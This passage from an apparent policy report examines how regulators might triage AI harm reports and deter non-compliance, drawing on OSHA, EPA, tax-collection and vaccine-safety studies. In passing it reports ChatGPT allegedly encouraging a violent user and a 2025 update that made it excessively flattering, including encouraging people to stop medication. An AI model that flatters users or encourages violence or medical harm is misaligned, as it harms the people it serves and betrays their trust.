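However, many American states require therapists to act when a patient seriously threatens someone, so the comparison supports referral in the most serious cases. It also offers the best available evidence on whether people stop confiding. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they introduced mandatory duties to warn, and estimated in 2014 that these laws increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts from their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Either way, fewer people at risk of violence would have received help.

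That finding comes from one study of therapists and may not apply to chatbots. If a chatbot encourages a violent user, as the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT did, society loses nothing when he stops confiding in it. The stronger worry is that police referrals could deter users whom a conversation would have calmed down. No comparable study has measured how referrals affect what people tell chatbots. The reactions Futurism collected show that some people are angry, which is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour would be.

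People in a mental health crisis have the most to lose from a mistaken referral. A police officer at the door can frighten someone who needed a nurse, and they can lose a job over an arrest even if prosecutors later drop the case. In the invented example, the looser threshold exposes 400 more innocent people to this to find nine more planners. OpenAI treats self-harm differently for a related reason. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes a company policy of not automatically referring users who may hurt only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

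Companies can also alert people other than the police. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, three months after it banned Van Rootselaar, and since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In February it announced plans for a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These alerts use no police time and may reach someone who knows whether the user is joking. They are a poor substitute for a police report when the user has a weapon and a plan. They can also be dangerous if the person alerted is the intended victim, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were members of her own family.

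The objections apply most strongly to referring people on weak evidence, and much less to dropping the requirement that an attack be imminent. A credible plan for an attack next spring deserves a referral as much as one for tonight, but it does not need an emergency call. The company can take a day to assemble the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and the police can check what they already know before deciding whether to visit the person.

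## Choosing among reports when there are too many to handle

A regulator with a backlog of harm reports has to choose which ones to investigate, as a police force does when it has too many referrals. How the regulator chooses can matter as much as the size of its staff.

### Staff and workload

The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 people at the time, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Forkast put the total at roughly 165 in August. The think tank Pour Demain considers this too few. It recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models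 alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

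Whether a unit has enough staff depends on how many reports it receives, and counts of news stories are only a rough guide to that number. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used an OECD database that collects AI incidents and hazards from news worldwide. It recorded about 20 a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023 and 844 in the busiest month of early 2024. If a serious incident took two evaluators two weeks, a unit of 36 that did nothing else would finish about 39 a month. Most of those 844 would have fallen outside the AI Office's remit, but investigating one in twenty would have taken all of the unit's time.

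There is less evidence on national authorities, which will receive reports about high-risk systems. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, reported in April that eight of the 27 member states were ready to enforce the AI Act. That source is weak, and a state that is ready to enforce the law may still lack enough staff. California's emergency services office should provide a first count of its reports in its annual report, due in January 2027. Totals from data protection and online safety regulators cover far more than AI.

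Legislators can limit the workload when they decide what companies must report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague duties can swamp a reporting system with poor data. They would start by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. This would keep many of the weakest reports out of the compulsory system, but someone would still have to sort the voluntary ones.

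### Four rules for choosing

An office can take reports in the order they arrive. This is simple and looks fair, but a report about an attack plan would wait behind last month's complaints about a chatbot's tone. The office can also choose at random, which gives every waiting report the same chance, whenever it came in. It can score each report for severity and start with the highest. Or staff can estimate how much harm their work on each report would avert, divide that by the hours it would take, and start with the highest result.

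Suppose an office has 40 hours to handle nine reports. One would take all 40 hours and avert 100 units of harm. The other eight would take five hours each and avert 20 units each. If the office ranks reports by severity, it picks the large report and averts 100 units. The small reports avert four units an hour, compared with 2.5 for the large one, so an office that ranks by harm averted per hour picks all eight and averts 160 units.

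In this example, even the two rules that ignore severity usually do better than the severity score. Under first come, first served, the office averts 160 units unless the big case arrives first, because once staff finish a small case, they don't have time for the big one and skip it. Random choice averts 153 units on average, for the same reason. These results depend on the cases differing so much in length, but they show how much harm an office can fail to avert when its score leaves out the time each case takes.

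The harm that acting on a report could prevent is also different from the harm already done. A wrong drug dose may have put someone in hospital, but if the developer has already corrected the fault, an investigation may prevent little further harm. A fake image that is still spreading may have done less damage so far, but an order to remove it could prevent most of the further damage.

Ranking cases by harm averted per hour can fail when a case doesn't fit in the time left. For example, an office with 40 hours might have a five-hour case that would avert 25 units of harm and a 40-hour case that would avert 160. The short case averts more per hour, so the office takes it first, leaving 35 hours, which is too few for the long one. The office averts 25 units when it could have averted 160. This matters less if staff can carry a long case over into the following week.

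Deadlines are a more serious complication. Suppose two cases each take a day. Handling one averts 50 units of harm whether staff do it today or tomorrow, while handling the other averts 30 units today but nothing tomorrow. Starting with the larger case averts 50 units over the two days, while starting with the urgent one averts 80. Triage staff therefore need to ask how much harm they could still avert after a delay, as well as how much they could avert now.

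The estimates take time too. If staff spend 15 minutes assessing each of 100 reports, they use up 25 of their 40 hours before they have helped anyone. They could instead spend one minute on each report, then 15 more on the 20 that look most promising. That would take six hours and 40 minutes, though they will miss some serious cases by reading so quickly.

### A simulated regulator

Cebrian, from a Spanish university, and two co-authors from the European Commission's research centre tested several of these rules in a computer simulation. Reports come from ordinary users, from crowdsourced projects such as public contests to find flaws in AI models, and from experts. For each report, the program draws a handling cost, an "accessibility" between 0 and 1 (how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem), and the damage the problem could do. The table shows typical values calculated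 from the paper's settings.

| Source | Reports a month | Median handling cost | Average accessibility | Damage scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | 25 | 4.5 | 0.71 | 100 |
| **Crowdsourced projects** | 12 | 7.4 | 0.50 | 200 |
| **Experts** | 5 | 20 | 0.29 | 500 |

Most reports describe modest damage and a few describe enormous damage. These extremes are most common among the expert reports.

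The priority rule ranks reports by the score log(1 + accessibility × damage). For example, a problem with accessibility 0.5 and damage 200 scores log(101), or about 4.6. A variant, called diversity-prioritised, balances this score against coverage of different types of risk, such as privacy, security and bias. The other two policies are random choice and first come, first served. The simulated regulator can handle half of the workload, and the researchers ran each policy 100 times.

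| Policy | Mean damage per report handled |
|---|---|
| **Priority** | 559 |
| **Diversity-weighted priority** | 458 |
| **Random** | 205 |
| **First come, first served** | 181 |

Each report handled under the priority rule involved about 3.1 times as much potential damage as one handled in order of arrival. But the priority rule also picked reports that took more work, with a mean of 11.18 units compared with 8.60. Per unit of work, its advantage falls to about 2.4 times, which is still large. The score doesn't include the work required, so a rule that divided potential damage by work might do better still.

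Neither random choice nor first come, first served selects reports by damage, so the gap between 205 and 181 is probably due to chance. A handful of extreme reports can shift an average even over 100 runs. The gap between the priority rule and the other policies is too wide to dismiss as chance, but its exact size is somewhat uncertain for the same reason.

The logarithm in the score compresses large differences. If the damage in the earlier example rises a hundredfold, from 200 to 20,000, the score only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. This doesn't affect the pure priority rule, because a logarithm keeps reports in the same order. It can matter when the office weighs the score against something else, such as variety. A minor report about a neglected type of risk could then outrank a catastrophic one more easily than if the score were proportional to damage.

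A bigger weakness is that the researchers had to assume the inputs. They chose settings that roughly resemble earlier studies of each kind of reporting, and one setting makes the harms experts report far more damaging than those users report. A rule that selects for damage will then favour experts, whatever the true value of users' reports. The simulation also measures only the potential damage in the reports the regulator handles, so it cannot show how much of that damage a real regulator would prevent.

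Cebrian and colleagues also applied their method to real data, including more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, of which over 150,000 contained toxic content. This shows that the rules can sort real material, but it does not test how they affect reporters or harm, because nobody had sent those conversations to a regulator as complaints.

### When neglected reporters give up

In the simulation, the regulator's choices also affect later reports. If it mostly handles expert reports, users see that theirs lead to nothing and send fewer, while experts get results and keep reporting. Developers have more reason to reduce the risks the regulator pursues than the ones it ignores. The regulator then misjudges which risks are common, and may take the drop in user complaints to mean that users have few problems.

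The effect can build up quickly. If user reports fell by 10% a month, they would drop from 25 in the first month to about 13 six months later.

The diversity-weighted rule partly guards against this by covering more types of risk. In the simulation, it addressed 18% less damage per report than the pure priority rule, a substantial loss. The researchers found that both rules could still neglect problems that the wider community reports, because covering every type of risk does not ensure that the office hears from every type of reporter. A regulator worried about losing its users could instead reserve some hours for their reports.

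### Evidence from workplace inspections

Better evidence on choosing cases comes from workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly eight million workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that aimed inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied its effects in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*.

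A shortage of inspectors made the study possible. Each year OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could manage and software picked that many at random. The researchers could therefore compare workplaces picked for inspection with otherwise similar ones that were not. Across the lists for 2001 to 2010, the lottery selected a workplace in 6,977 cases and passed one over in 9,164, according to the study's online appendix.

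Johnson and colleagues found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. They valued this benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

The analysis that the researchers had specified in advance gave a weaker result. It found that injuries fell by 4% at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 fewer injuries each, over a slightly shorter period, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The foundation, which supported the study, called this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence because the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the difference may come from how the two analyses treat workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later anyway. Even at the lower estimate, an inspection costing $3,400 would repay its cost about 12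 times over.

The researchers then estimated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections and a different way of choosing. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the main results:

- If OSHA had chosen the workplaces with the most injuries over several past years, it would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as it did.
- If it had used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries, it would have averted 2.1 times as many.
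- If it had used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, it would have averted 2.2 times as many.

OSHA never tried these rules, so the figures are estimates. To avoid overstating the accuracy of their predictions, the researchers trained the software on half of the data and tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits. They found similar benefits when they trained it only on lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied it to later lists.

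Most of the gain came from using more years of data, which requires no machine learning. OSHA had relied on a single year's injury rate, but one freak accident can raise a workplace's rate, which then returns to normal without any inspection. A four-year record better identifies lasting problems. A simple rule is also easier to explain to the companies it affects. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' own summary in The Regulatory Review, acknowledges that the "black box" nature of many algorithms raises concerns about transparency and fairness.

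An AI regulator could likewise rank chatbot apps by a year of verified faults instead of last month's complaints. It would need records that are comparable across companies, like those OSHA's survey had collected for years. Machine learning would be of little use for choosing among frontier developers, because there are too few of them to train it on. It is better suited to the much larger number of companies that build apps on their models. A year's record would not cover a model released last week, so new products would need a separate check.

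### Why some checks should be random

A regulator that checks only the highest scores never learns whether its low scores are right. OSHA's targeting depended on injuries that companies reported themselves, so a dangerous workplace that hid its injuries looked safe. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* described these firms as wolves that the agency failed to find while it inspected "sheep in wolves' clothing", workplaces that had high injury rates but complied with the rules. To catch some of the firms that hid injuries, OSHA included a few workplaces on its lists each year that had reported very low rates or had not answered the survey.

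An AI developer that rarely searches its logs has few incidents to report, so it could look safe. A regulator that checks only developers with many reports will therefore concentrate on the more careful ones.

Random checks also let a regulator measure the effects of its work. The OSHA study could separate the effect of inspections from the effect of choosing bad workplaces only because a lottery decided which ones were inspected. In an earlier study, the same researchers used random inspections in California and found a 9.4% fall in injury rates and a 26% fall in injury costs. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reports no evidence of lower employment at inspected firms. An AI regulator could likewise use a lottery among cases of similar priority to learn whether its interventions reduce later faults.

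When an office picks a small share of its reports at random, it gives up only the lowest-scoring reports it would otherwise have handled. Suppose it receives 100 reports a month and can handle 50. It handles the 45 with the highest scores and picks five at random from the other 55, in place of the reports ranked 46th to 50th. After a year, it has checked 60 low-scoring reports. If 5% of low-scoring reports are serious, the office has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then investigate why the score was wrong.

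Five checks a month are mainly useful for correcting the office's scoring, since they will help few of the people behind the low-scoring reports. They also give every company some chance of a visit, which affects compliance, as the next section explains. Reports that may involve immediate danger should stay out of the lottery, because it would be indefensible to leave an attack plan unread to improve the data.

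### How weak reports can reveal a pattern

The complaints in sample report (e) of mild dependence on a companion chatbot would rank low under any rule that scores reports one at a time, but together they may show that one version of the product is worse than the others.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares how two American systems handle reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or other company, which must respond to the customer. The researchers know of no law or enforcement action that came from studying the complaints together, even though academics have found worrying trends in them. The vaccine safety database exists to find patterns. One report of a side effect proves very little, so officials look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

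Social media can also show, by accident, how common a problem is. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples, including some in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. The researchers suspect that likes and reposts helped by showing how many people had the same problem. They contrast this with Reddit accounts from around the same time of people who developed severe "spiritual delusions" during long use of ChatGPT. Those accounts brought no comparably quick response. The delusions were harder to fix than a bad update, but the public also heard about them as individual stories, which didn't show how common the problem was.

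A more reliable method compares who sends reports with who uses the product. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out what this comparison can show. Suppose 30% of a companion chatbot's users have a new version, and they send 60% of the reports of dependence. Their share of reports is twice their share of users, but they may also be quicker to complain. If they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as users in general, then harm is at least 1.6 times (2 ÷ 1.25) as common among them as among users in general.

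This comparison becomes more reliable as reports accumulate, even if no single report is more convincing. If both versions were equally harmful and their users equally likely to complain, six or more of the first ten reports would still come from the new version about 5% of the time. With 100 reports, 60 or more would come from the new version less than once in a million times.

An office that repeats the test after every new report, and for many groups of users, has many chances to raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use tests that set a stricter standard to allow for repeated checks, and make it stricter again for the number of groups. They tried three such tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, dividing people into 29 groups by age and sex. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports,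 depending on the test and how strict it was. If run at the time, the tests would have flagged this group between 22 February and 20 April 2021.

The researchers had an easier task than a regulator would face with a new product because they already knew to look for myocarditis, although doctors' case reports could have given officials the same clue in early 2021. They needed to know how many people in each group had received the vaccine, and had to estimate some of those numbers. An AI regulator would have to get the equivalent figures from the developer, such as how many people use each version of a chatbot.

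The assumption about who complains is the weakest part of the method. The office cannot tell from reports alone whether one group is in more danger or just more willing to report. If a newspaper runs a story about the new version, users of that version may send three times as many reports without suffering more harm. The office could test for this by surveying a random sample of users of both versions, or by checking whether reports about unrelated faults also rose.

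Before it looks for patterns, an office should join reports that describe the same event. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, an average of more than four per incident, and most were news reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). A pattern may also be old by the time it appears. In a sample of 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days before a report, so it helps to record both when the harm happened and when the report arrived.

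Counting reports takes much less time than investigating them. If 2,000 users report dependence and each report takes an hour to assess, the office needs 2,000 hours. If staff spend a minute on each one and record only the date, the version and the type of harm, they need about 33. If the new version stands out, they can open one case against the developer and spend 40 hours on it. A repair that averted a tenth of a unit of harm for each of the 2,000 people would avert 200 units. Including the sorting time, that is about 2.7 units an hour, slightly better than the 100-unit case in the earlier example. This figure excludes any harm averted for users who never complained.

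Someone has to read a report of an attack plan individually, and soon, however many other reports are waiting. It may be the only report of its kind that the office ever receives about that user, and no later report will make it easier to understand.

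## How weak enforcement changes whether companies comply

A backlog of harm reports also affects companies the regulator never investigates. If companies know that half of all reports will go unread, some may decide that ignoring a fault is cheaper than fixing it. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker set out the basic rule for predicting such decisions.

### The expected penalty

The expected penalty for a violation is the chance of being penalised multiplied by the size of the penalty. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) summarises Becker's rule that the expected penalty must exceed the expected benefit to deter an offence. If a firm has a 10% chance of paying a fine of 10, the expected penalty is 1. A firm that would gain 2 by breaking the rules, and cares only about money, will break them. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected penalty is 3 and the same firm will comply.

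*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example based on India's data protection law. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that neglects its safeguards risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage worth another billion. At a 15% chance of both, neglect costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies. Compliance is cheaper at any chance above 2.9%, which suggests that the fines are large enough and that the regulator's ability to detect breaches is the weak point. But that 2.9% is the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance that the breach is punished. If a careless company has a breach only one year in ten, the regulator must punish about 29% of breaches to make compliance cheaper than neglect.

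Raising fines may not make up for a shortage of enforcement staff. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) recounts Becker's argument that a government can always spend less on detection and keep the expected penalty the same by punishing more harshly. For example, a 1% chance of a fine of 100 has the same expected value as a 10% chance of a fine of 10. But regulators find it hard to justify harsh penalties for isolated failures, because no system of rules can prevent every failure (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). People also tend to give too little weight to small risks of disaster, so a 1% chance of ruin may deter a manager less than the expected penalty suggests.

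Imposing the maximum fine for every offence also removes the reason to stop at a minor one. If a chatbot with filters that sometimes fail brings the same fine as one with no filters, a developer that expects to be in breach anyway can save money by removing them. Bond and Hagerty find that the case for punishing lesser offences less severely is strongest when offending is widespread and investigators are overstretched.

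### A hundred firms and ten cases

Becker's rule is simplest when the chance of punishment is fixed, but when a regulator is short of staff, that chance depends on how many other firms are violating. Suppose each of the 100 firms in an industry would gain 2 a year by violating, and the regulator can complete ten cases a year, each ending in a fine of 10.

| Firms violating | Chance of a fine | Expected penalty | Net gain from violating |
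|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| **80** | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| **50** | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| **20** | 50% | 5 | −3 |
| **10 or fewer** | 100% | 10 | −8 |

If all 100 firms violate, each expects to lose 1 and gain 2, so none has a reason to stop. If nobody violates, a firm that starts will certainly pay 10, so none has a reason to start. With more than 50 violators, violating pays, and each firm that joins lowers the risk for the others. With fewer than 50, violators do better to stop, and each one that does raises the risk for the rest. The same firms, fines and staff can therefore produce either full compliance, with no firms punished, or capacity overload, with ten punished a year.

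A temporary increase in enforcement staff can have a lasting effect on compliance. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) gives the example of 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. One officer can write 100 tickets a day, so if everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is only $3. With four officers it is $12, and commuters start to pay for parking. Once nearly all of them do, one officer is enough to keep them paying, and the other three can move to another car park.

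A temporary cut can have a lasting effect too. Suppose 40 of the 100 firms will violate whatever the penalty, perhaps because they are incompetent. With ten cases a year, the next firm to violate would face an expected penalty of about 2.4, so the other 60 comply. If a budget cut reduces capacity to eight cases, the expected penalty drops just below 2 and all 60 have a reason to violate. Once all 100 firms are violating, restoring capacity to ten cases raises the expected penalty only to 1, so the 60 still have a reason to violate. The regulator would need capacity for more than 20 cases a year to make them comply again.

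This model assumes that the regulator knows who is violating and lacks only the staff to pursue them, so it suits a regulator with many credible harm reports. If the regulator must instead find violations by inspecting ten of the 100 firms at random, a violator has a 10% chance of a fine no matter how many others violate. The expected penalty is always 1, and full compliance cannot sustain itself. Accurate harm reports therefore do more than help the regulator choose cases, because without them a violator that reforms does not increase the risk for the rest.

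### Moving the threat from firm to firm

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed in 2009 that an enforcer can escape overload without extra staff. According to their abstract, reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), they used game theory and computer simulations to compare random enforcement with dynamic concentration. Dynamic concentration focuses enforcement on a few targets until they comply, then moves the freed capacity to the next.

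In the 100-firm industry, the regulator could publish a ranking and promise always to pursue the highest-ranked violators first. Each of the top ten firms would be sure to be fined 10 for a violation that gained it 2, so all ten would comply. With no cases to bring against them, the regulator could threaten the next ten. The first ten would keep complying because they would still be at the top of the list. If every firm reasons this way, all 100 comply and the regulator never imposes a fine.

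Kleiman gives a two-person example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al first if he violates, Al complies. Bob would then be certain to be penalized if he violated, so he complies too.

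According to the abstract, concentrating enforcement works especially well after a warning. People notice certain punishment more easily than a modest increase in risk. A driver who normally has a 10% chance of a ticket each day would get tickets on two consecutive days only 1% of the time, so a second ticket suggests that something has changed. But Kleiman warns that a ranking nobody can work out has no more effect than a threat nobody delivers, and that an agency known for bluffing will have to punish more people later to be believed.

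### A trial with taxpayers in Lima

The best field test of this idea comes from tax collection. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment run with Jesús María, a fairly wealthy district of Lima that could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts a month. The experiment randomly divided 13,432 people with overdue taxes into two groups. For one group, the district followed its usual practice of warning most debtors at once and, about three months later, seizing money mainly from those who owed the most. For the other, it ranked the debtors and gave those at the top a deadline, on average six weeks away. As people paid, others moved up into their places.

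The district collected 9.2% more tax from the second group than from the first, although it seized money about as often (533 times versus 531) and sent only about a third as many notices and legal writs. After adjusting for a few very large payments, the estimated gain was 7.5%. This is a real improvement, but it is far from the complete compliance that the theory predicts.

People need time to find the money, and in laboratory experiments they rarely think more than two or three steps ahead. The 90th firm on a regulator's list is therefore unlikely to comply just from working out what the first 89 will do. Most residents of Jesús María also paid on time, so the trial did not start from mass evasion. The district already knew what each person owed, so it did not have to detect violations.

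Three details of the study would matter to a regulator that wanted to copy it:

- Debtors who learned that they were at the bottom of the list became slightly less likely to pay. A published ranking tells the firms at the bottom that they are safe for now.
- Threatening somewhat more people than the district can punish may work better than a perfect match. In one of the paper's examples, a city can seize money from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, 100 pay over 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, 150 do, and the city can still punish the 20 in each batch who refuse.
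- Stubborn debtors limit how far down the list the threat can reach. In the 100-firm industry, if one firm in five refuses to comply whatever happens, ten refusals among the first 50 firms will use up all ten cases, and the other 50 firms will have nothing to fear.

Kapon and colleagues therefore rank people by how much they are likely to pay relative to the enforcement capacity they are likely to use. An AI regulator that followed this rule would start with the companies most likely to comply. That frees staff quickly, but it leaves the most stubborn companies until last, and they may be the most dangerous. This order conflicts with triage by harm averted unless the regulator also counts the harm it can avert later with the time it saves.

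### A handful of very large developers

Dynamic concentration requires firms to know the order of priority, the regulator to see violations, and punishment to follow quickly. The first condition is easy to meet with frontier AI developers, because there are so few that a regulator can write to each one.

Whether the regulator can see violations depends on the harm. The images Grok generated were public, but the evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's own logs. A developer at the top of the list has little reason to fear penalties for violations that only it can see.

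Quick punishment is the condition regulators have met least well. Ofcom's Grok investigation, for example, is unfinished. If a regulator's only team spends two years on one developer, another developer can ignore the threat of punishment during that time.

Coordinated violations are also easier when there are only a few developers. Kleiman concedes that all 1,000 commuters could overwhelm the officer again if they agreed to park illegally on the same day, but he considers this unlikely unless they hold a meeting. Four AI developers would not need to meet, because each can see when a rival releases a model without the usual safety tests and can follow within weeks. On the other hand, persuading one of the four to comply brings a quarter of the market into compliance.

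The fine must also exceed what the company gains by not complying. If skipping a month of safety tests is worth €50 million to a developer that faces a maximum fine of €300 million in the EU, the fine will deter it if it thinks the chance of receiving that fine is above one in six. Under California's $1 million maximum, the developer would still gain by skipping the tests even if punishment were certain, so hiring more investigators would not solve the problem.

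How much a developer gains by violating the rules is uncertain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance will cost a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. If so, modest fines could deter violations. But that prediction may leave out the cost of a late release, which could matter more to a company in a close race than the cost of the tests.

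### Why firms comply when fines are rare

Becker's rule predicts far more pollution than inspectors find. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that most firms complied with American environmental regulations even though regulators inspected them infrequently and seldom fined the violators they caught. The fines they did impose were small compared with the cost of compliance.

His explanation is that regulators treat firms differently according to their records, as Friesen (2001) describes in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. Regulators divide firms into an ordinary group and a target group. If an inspector finds a violation at a firm in the ordinary group, the firm moves to the target group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. It can leave once an inspector finds it in compliance. As in the repeated game behind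 the enforcement pyramid, a firm has to consider how its conduct today will affect its treatment later.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Compliance costs a firm 3 a year. An ordinary firm has a 10% chance of inspection each year. If the inspection finds a violation, the firm pays no fine but moves to the target group. A target firm has a 20% chance of inspection and pays 10 if it is found in violation, so its expected penalty is 2. That is less than the cost of complying, so a firm that applied Becker's rule one year at a time would never comply.

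Over many years, however, a firm that always violates ends up in the target group permanently and pays an average of 2 a year. A firm that complies only while it is in the target group stays there for about five years, at a total cost of 15, and then violates for about ten years at no cost, which averages 1 a year. The firm therefore chooses to comply a third of the time. No single year's expected penalty would justify complying, but complying gives the firm a chance to leave the target group.

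Friesen also shows that a target group gives the regulator no advantage if it wants every firm to comply all the time, because a firm that always complies never enters the group and has no reason to fear it. The expected penalty for ordinary firms must then exceed the cost of compliance. Harrington's scheme would suit a fault that a regulator can tolerate for a while, such as a companion chatbot that does too little to discourage dependence, but not poor security around model weights, since one lapse may be enough for someone to steal them.

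The puzzle has other explanations. *Regulatory dealing* proposes that an agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Some managers also comply because they think they should, as Braithwaite found in nursing homes. An AI regulator could not tell from high compliance and few fines alone which explanation was right.

### What escalating scrutiny achieves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a system much like Harrington's. A plant that breaks air pollution rules becomes a regular violator, and one with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator". High priority violators face more inspections, larger fines and firm deadlines, and can leave that status only after resolving every outstanding violation. One Texas oil refinery became a high priority violator in 2011 after a leak. The next year, it had a minor release similar to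 earlier ones and was fined twice as much as it otherwise would have been. It left the status in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this escalation of sanctions. They followed 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The plants complied 95.6% of the time, and 88.4% of them complied throughout. Fines for plants in high priority status were about 13 times as large as those for regular violators.

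The researchers used plants' decisions about when to invest in cleaner equipment to infer how costly plants found investment, inspections, fines and priority status. They then simulated a policy with the same fines for all violators and no other cost attached to priority status. With total fines unchanged, the share of plants in that status rose from 1.4% to 30.8%, and pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep damage constant instead, the regulator would have had to raise average fines by 519%, from $320 to $1,980 per plant each quarter.

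These results come from simulations, and the exact figures are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the higher average fine runs from $1,465 to $6,750, but even the low end is more than four times the original $320, so the main finding does not depend on the exact estimate. Further escalation can add little. When Blundell and colleagues doubled the fines for high priority violators in the model, pollution damage fell by only about 3%.

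In 2012 the EPA told Florida that its penalties for high priority violations were too low, and the state raised them while treating plants without such violations much as before. Blundell compared Florida's plants with similar plants in nearby states and found that emissions fell by roughly 31% across all of Florida's plants. Compliance improved most among plants that already had violations. Emissions also fell at plants outside priority status, which suggests that their operators wanted to avoid it, although Blundell does not rule out other explanations.

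Attention from regulators and the public can also affect whether companies comply. The EPA kept a monthly watch list of priority violators whose cases were dragging on. KVPR (2013), a Californian radio station, reported that close to 400 of about 1,600 high priority violators were on the list because regulators appeared to be neglecting them. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) estimated that a plant's probability of violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it first went on the list. The list was meant for internal use, but some versions became public from late 2011. Evans attributes a fall of 15 to 23 percentage points to their release. The EPA abolished the list in 2014.

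Fining one firm can lead others to comply. Shimshack and Ward's study of water pollution, *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), found that an additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other plants as on the plant that was fined. An overloaded regulator may therefore improve compliance more by finishing one visible case than by opening ten.

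### From smokestacks to chatbots

The principle that a bad record should bring closer scrutiny until the company reforms carries over to AI fairly easily. The size of the effects is harder to carry over, because regulators routinely measure pollution but have no comparable measure of how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Plants report their own emissions and can face criminal charges for lying, and inspectors generally make a full check at least once every five years. Without a comparable measure for AI, closer scrutiny could fall on the most candid developers, as with OSHA's self-reported injuries.

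Pollution controls also last longer than many AI safeguards. A plant that installs new equipment will probably still have it after the inspector leaves, but an AI developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon and may replace the whole model within months. A regulator that shifts its threat of enforcement to the next firm therefore needs a way to notice when the first one stops complying, such as repeating the same tests on each new model.

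The number of firms also matters. Blundell and colleagues could estimate how plants respond because they had data on 107,705 of them, but nobody can do the same with a few frontier developers. The many companies that build apps on other firms' models are a closer match to the plants, and dynamic concentration could suit them. A regulator might warn the ten largest nudify apps, act against any that ignored the warning, and then warn the next ten. But an app, unlike a power plant, can change its name and reopen the next week, so the regulator would have to track owners as well as apps to escalate its response.

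*Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, by Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, may be the pollution study that best matches the situation of large AI developers. In 1999 the EPA sued the owners of 46 power plants. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell at the plants most likely to be targeted. Large, well-advised companies can evidently respond to a threat of enforcement before the regulator acts, if they believe the threat.

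### What AI companies have done so far

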